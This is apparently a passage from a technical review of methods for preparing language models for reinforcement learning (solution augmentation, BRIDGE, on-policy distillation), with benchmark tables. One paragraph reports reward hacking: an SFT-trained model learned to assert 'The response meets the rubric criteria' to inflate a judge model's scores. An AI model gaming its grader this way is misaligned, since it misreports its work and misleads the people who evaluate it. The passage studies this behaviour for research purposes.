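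But the final differences are small. With both Qwen models, EquivAug scored less than 0.1 points higher than training on the original solutions, or about one test problem. In a separate experiment with the same settings, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% instead of 77.0%. This 1.9-point difference is larger than five of EquivAug's six leads over the next-best method on the two benchmarks. Using up to 20 solutions per problem instead of 5 lowered the score to 73.1%.

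Liu, Chen and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.77 between diversity after SFT and accuracy after reinforcement learning, but each correlation compares only four methods. Some results on FOLIO do not fit this pattern. The original FOLIO data contain only the answers, so models trained on them showed almost no diversity. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on these data still reached 75.6% accuracy after reinforcement learning, ahead of the more diverse models trained on paraphrases (72.5%) and on the model's own solutions (69.0%).

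The only evidence about exploration is entropy, which was highest for EquivAug during reinforcement learning with Llama. Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't report pass@k or the share of groups with mixed results. Also, many of the rewrites only regroup the same calculation, which would hardly help a model that has misunderstood the problem.

### Demonstrations that contain a wrong turn

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, found little benefit from a similar kind of variety. They used computer-generated arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others but can still be calculated in several valid orders. One of their baselines added solutions in different orders to the SFT data.

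The paper's own method, BRIDGE, gives one solution per problem but adds three behaviours to it. Reflection means starting on a quantity that can't be computed yet, recognising the problem and going back. Information analysis means collecting the relevant facts before a calculation. Subgoal computation means performing only one operation at a time. The table shows accuracy on the two benchmarks, PromptBench and iGSM.

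| SFT data | Qwen-1.5B, PromptBench: SFT | After RL | Llama-1B, PromptBench: SFT | After RL | Qwen-1.5B, iGSM: SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 13.6% | 37.8% | 12.6% | 27.8% | 40.2% | 46.2% |
| Several orders | 18.6% | 34.2% | 9.2% | 25.2% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| BRIDGE | 2.2% | 55.2% | 6.0% | 47.6% | 44.8% | 91.4% |

On PromptBench, BRIDGE produced the worst models after SFT and the best after reinforcement learning. On iGSM, it also raised accuracy after SFT, so the method doesn't have to lower accuracy at first. Training on solutions in several orders brought no gain in these comparisons and at most 3.4 points on iGSM with the other two models. However, this baseline used two to four times as many examples for the same number of epochs, so overtraining may have hidden some of its benefit.

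Exploration explains only part of BRIDGE's success. Reflection raised the entropy of the model's outputs, but the other two behaviours helped by making correct solutions more probable. Breaking a calculation into single operations is useful whether or not the model's answers vary more. Each behaviour alone increased the gain from reinforcement learning with Qwen-1.5B, but with Llama single behaviours added little and only the combination worked well.

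Cen and colleagues also calculated how one GRPO update on a problem affects performance on others. If a share α of the rollouts for the problem is correct, the effect is proportional to

√(α(1 − α)) × (alignment with correct rollouts − alignment with wrong ones).

The first factor is 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct, 0.33 when one in eight is, and 0 when all are correct or all are wrong. Alignment measures how closely the gradient from a rollout matches the gradients that would improve answers to other problems. By the paper's estimates, BRIDGE produced mixed results on more problems and made each update more useful for other problems. Selecting problems that the ordinary SFT model solved between one and seven times in eight didn't improve that model's final accuracy, so having many mixed groups at the start was not enough.

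### Teacher probabilities on the student's own text

In SFT, the model learns to continue text from another source, however varied the demonstrations are. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies probabilities for the next token at every position. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to prepare models for reinforcement learning on health and science questions that have no single correct answer.

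The reward in these experiments comes from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. If someone asks about neck pain from using a phone, an answer might earn 9 points for explaining how to relieve it and lose 5 for not recommending medical help if numbness develops. A judge model marks which criteria apply, and the reward is the answer's total points divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Distillation works as follows:

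1. The student writes an answer without seeing the rubric.
2. The teacher receives the question, the rubric and the student's text. At each position it calculates its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution q to the student's distribution π, added up over the positions in the student's answer:

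loss = Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ πₜ).

The gradient of the distillation loss on the logits at each position is π − q, compared with π − e in SFT, where π is the student's distribution, q is the teacher's, and e is the one-hot vector for the target token. If the teacher assigns two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, the gradient is zero when the student assigns them the same probabilities. Distillation also provides a target for every token, while rubric-based reinforcement learning provides one score for the whole answer.

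The table gives scores on 500 health questions that weren't in the training data.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| SFT | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Distillation | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| Distillation, then RL | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.634 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result for every model. With Qwen2.5-3B, the distilled model scored lower than the SFT model before reinforcement learning but higher afterwards. With Llama, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Longer SFT also lowered the two larger models' scores after reinforcement learning, while longer distillation did little harm.

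Another possible reason, besides lost diversity, is that on a set of science questions the SFT model learned during reinforcement learning to claim that it had done the work, writing sentences such as "The response meets the rubric criteria." After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75% of its answers, compared with 2% of the distilled model's. Stricter grading of the flagged answers reduced the SFT model's average score from 0.83 to 0.40 and left the distilled model's at 0.89. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the SFT model picked up the claims from demonstrations the teacher wrote while it could see the rubric. The claims also weakened the training signal, because in 41% of the SFT model's groups all eight answers received full marks.

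### The student's text and the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation differs from SFT in two ways. The student is trained on text it generated itself, and it learns from the teacher's full probabilities rather than from single tokens. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested these differences separately on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that works with text and images. They also compared two directions of KL divergence. Forward KL, which Wang, Shi and colleagues used, penalises the student for giving low probability to continuations that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the student gives them 99% and 1%. Forward KL is then 1.18 and reverse KL is 0.46, so forward KL does more to preserve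 alternatives.

| Text | Target | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | No preparation | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Teacher's | Single tokens (SFT) | 52.9% | 61.3% |
| Teacher's | Full probabilities, reverse KL | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| Teacher's | Full probabilities, forward KL | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Student's | Full probabilities, reverse KL | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| Student's | Full probabilities, forward KL | 60.2% | 64.9% |

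Averaged over 20 benchmarks, training with full probabilities on the teacher's text gave little or no advantage over SFT after reinforcement learning. Using the student's own text improved the final average score by 1.1 points with reverse KL and 5.7 points with forward KL. This fits the mismatch that Liu, Yang and colleagues described between training a model on a teacher's text and having it continue its own.

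In a second, text-only experiment, the distilled version of Qwen3-8B reached 59.2% after reinforcement learning, compared with 51.9% for the original model and 47.5% for the SFT version. Before reinforcement learning, the distilled and original models had almost the same pass@64 (80.0% and 80.4%) and share of mixed groups (about 54%). Their entropy at words typical of reasoning was also similar (1.05 and 0.97), while the SFT model's was 0.24. Low entropy may have held the SFT model back, but neither entropy nor coverage explains why the distilled model finished 7 points ahead of the original.

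Dong and colleagues suggest that the distilled model's alternatives were better, since its probabilities were closer to the teacher's. The measured difference was small, and they didn't test whether it caused the improvement. Their configuration lists one random seed per training stage, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

### More entropy from a hotter teacher

Wang, Shi and colleagues tested whether SFT would work better with more entropy. They sampled new demonstrations from the teacher for the same 4,500 health questions, at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 and with a wider choice of tokens. Fine-tuning on these raised the student's entropy, but after 200 steps of reinforcement learning its training reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for the student trained on the original demonstrations and 0.776 for the distilled student.

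The higher-temperature demonstrations left the student's entropy below the distilled model's, so a larger increase might still have helped. The scores are also rewards on sampled training answers, not results on new questions. But the quality of the demonstrations doesn't seem to explain the gap. In another test with three runs per method, fine-tuning on the best or the worst four of eight teacher answers gave similar scores after 300 steps, and distillation still had the highest average.

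These results are evidence against treating entropy as a target in its own right. Suppose two models use method A in 70% of their rollouts. In the other 30%, the first uses method B and the second writes nonsense. The choice between the two options has an entropy of 0.61 in both models. On problems that only method B solves, a group of eight rollouts from the first model contains both correct and incorrect answers 94% of the time, while a group from the second never does. If the nonsense takes many forms, the second model has the higher total entropy. An equation that predicts accuracy from entropy alone, like the one Cui and colleagues fitted, can't distinguish these models.

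In the board games, the added variety came from moves the solver had approved. Raising the teacher's temperature instead makes every unlikely token more likely, including those that make the answer worse. Diversity measures based on meaning can be misleading too. The highest diversity that Liu, Chen and colleagues measured, 0.50, came from a model that switched erratically between short answers and long restatements of the premises.

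Varied demonstrations can also include wrong steps. The reflections in BRIDGE begin with a step that can't work, then show how to recover from it. A model that has learned to recover can turn a bad start into a correct rollout, which reinforcement learning can then reward.
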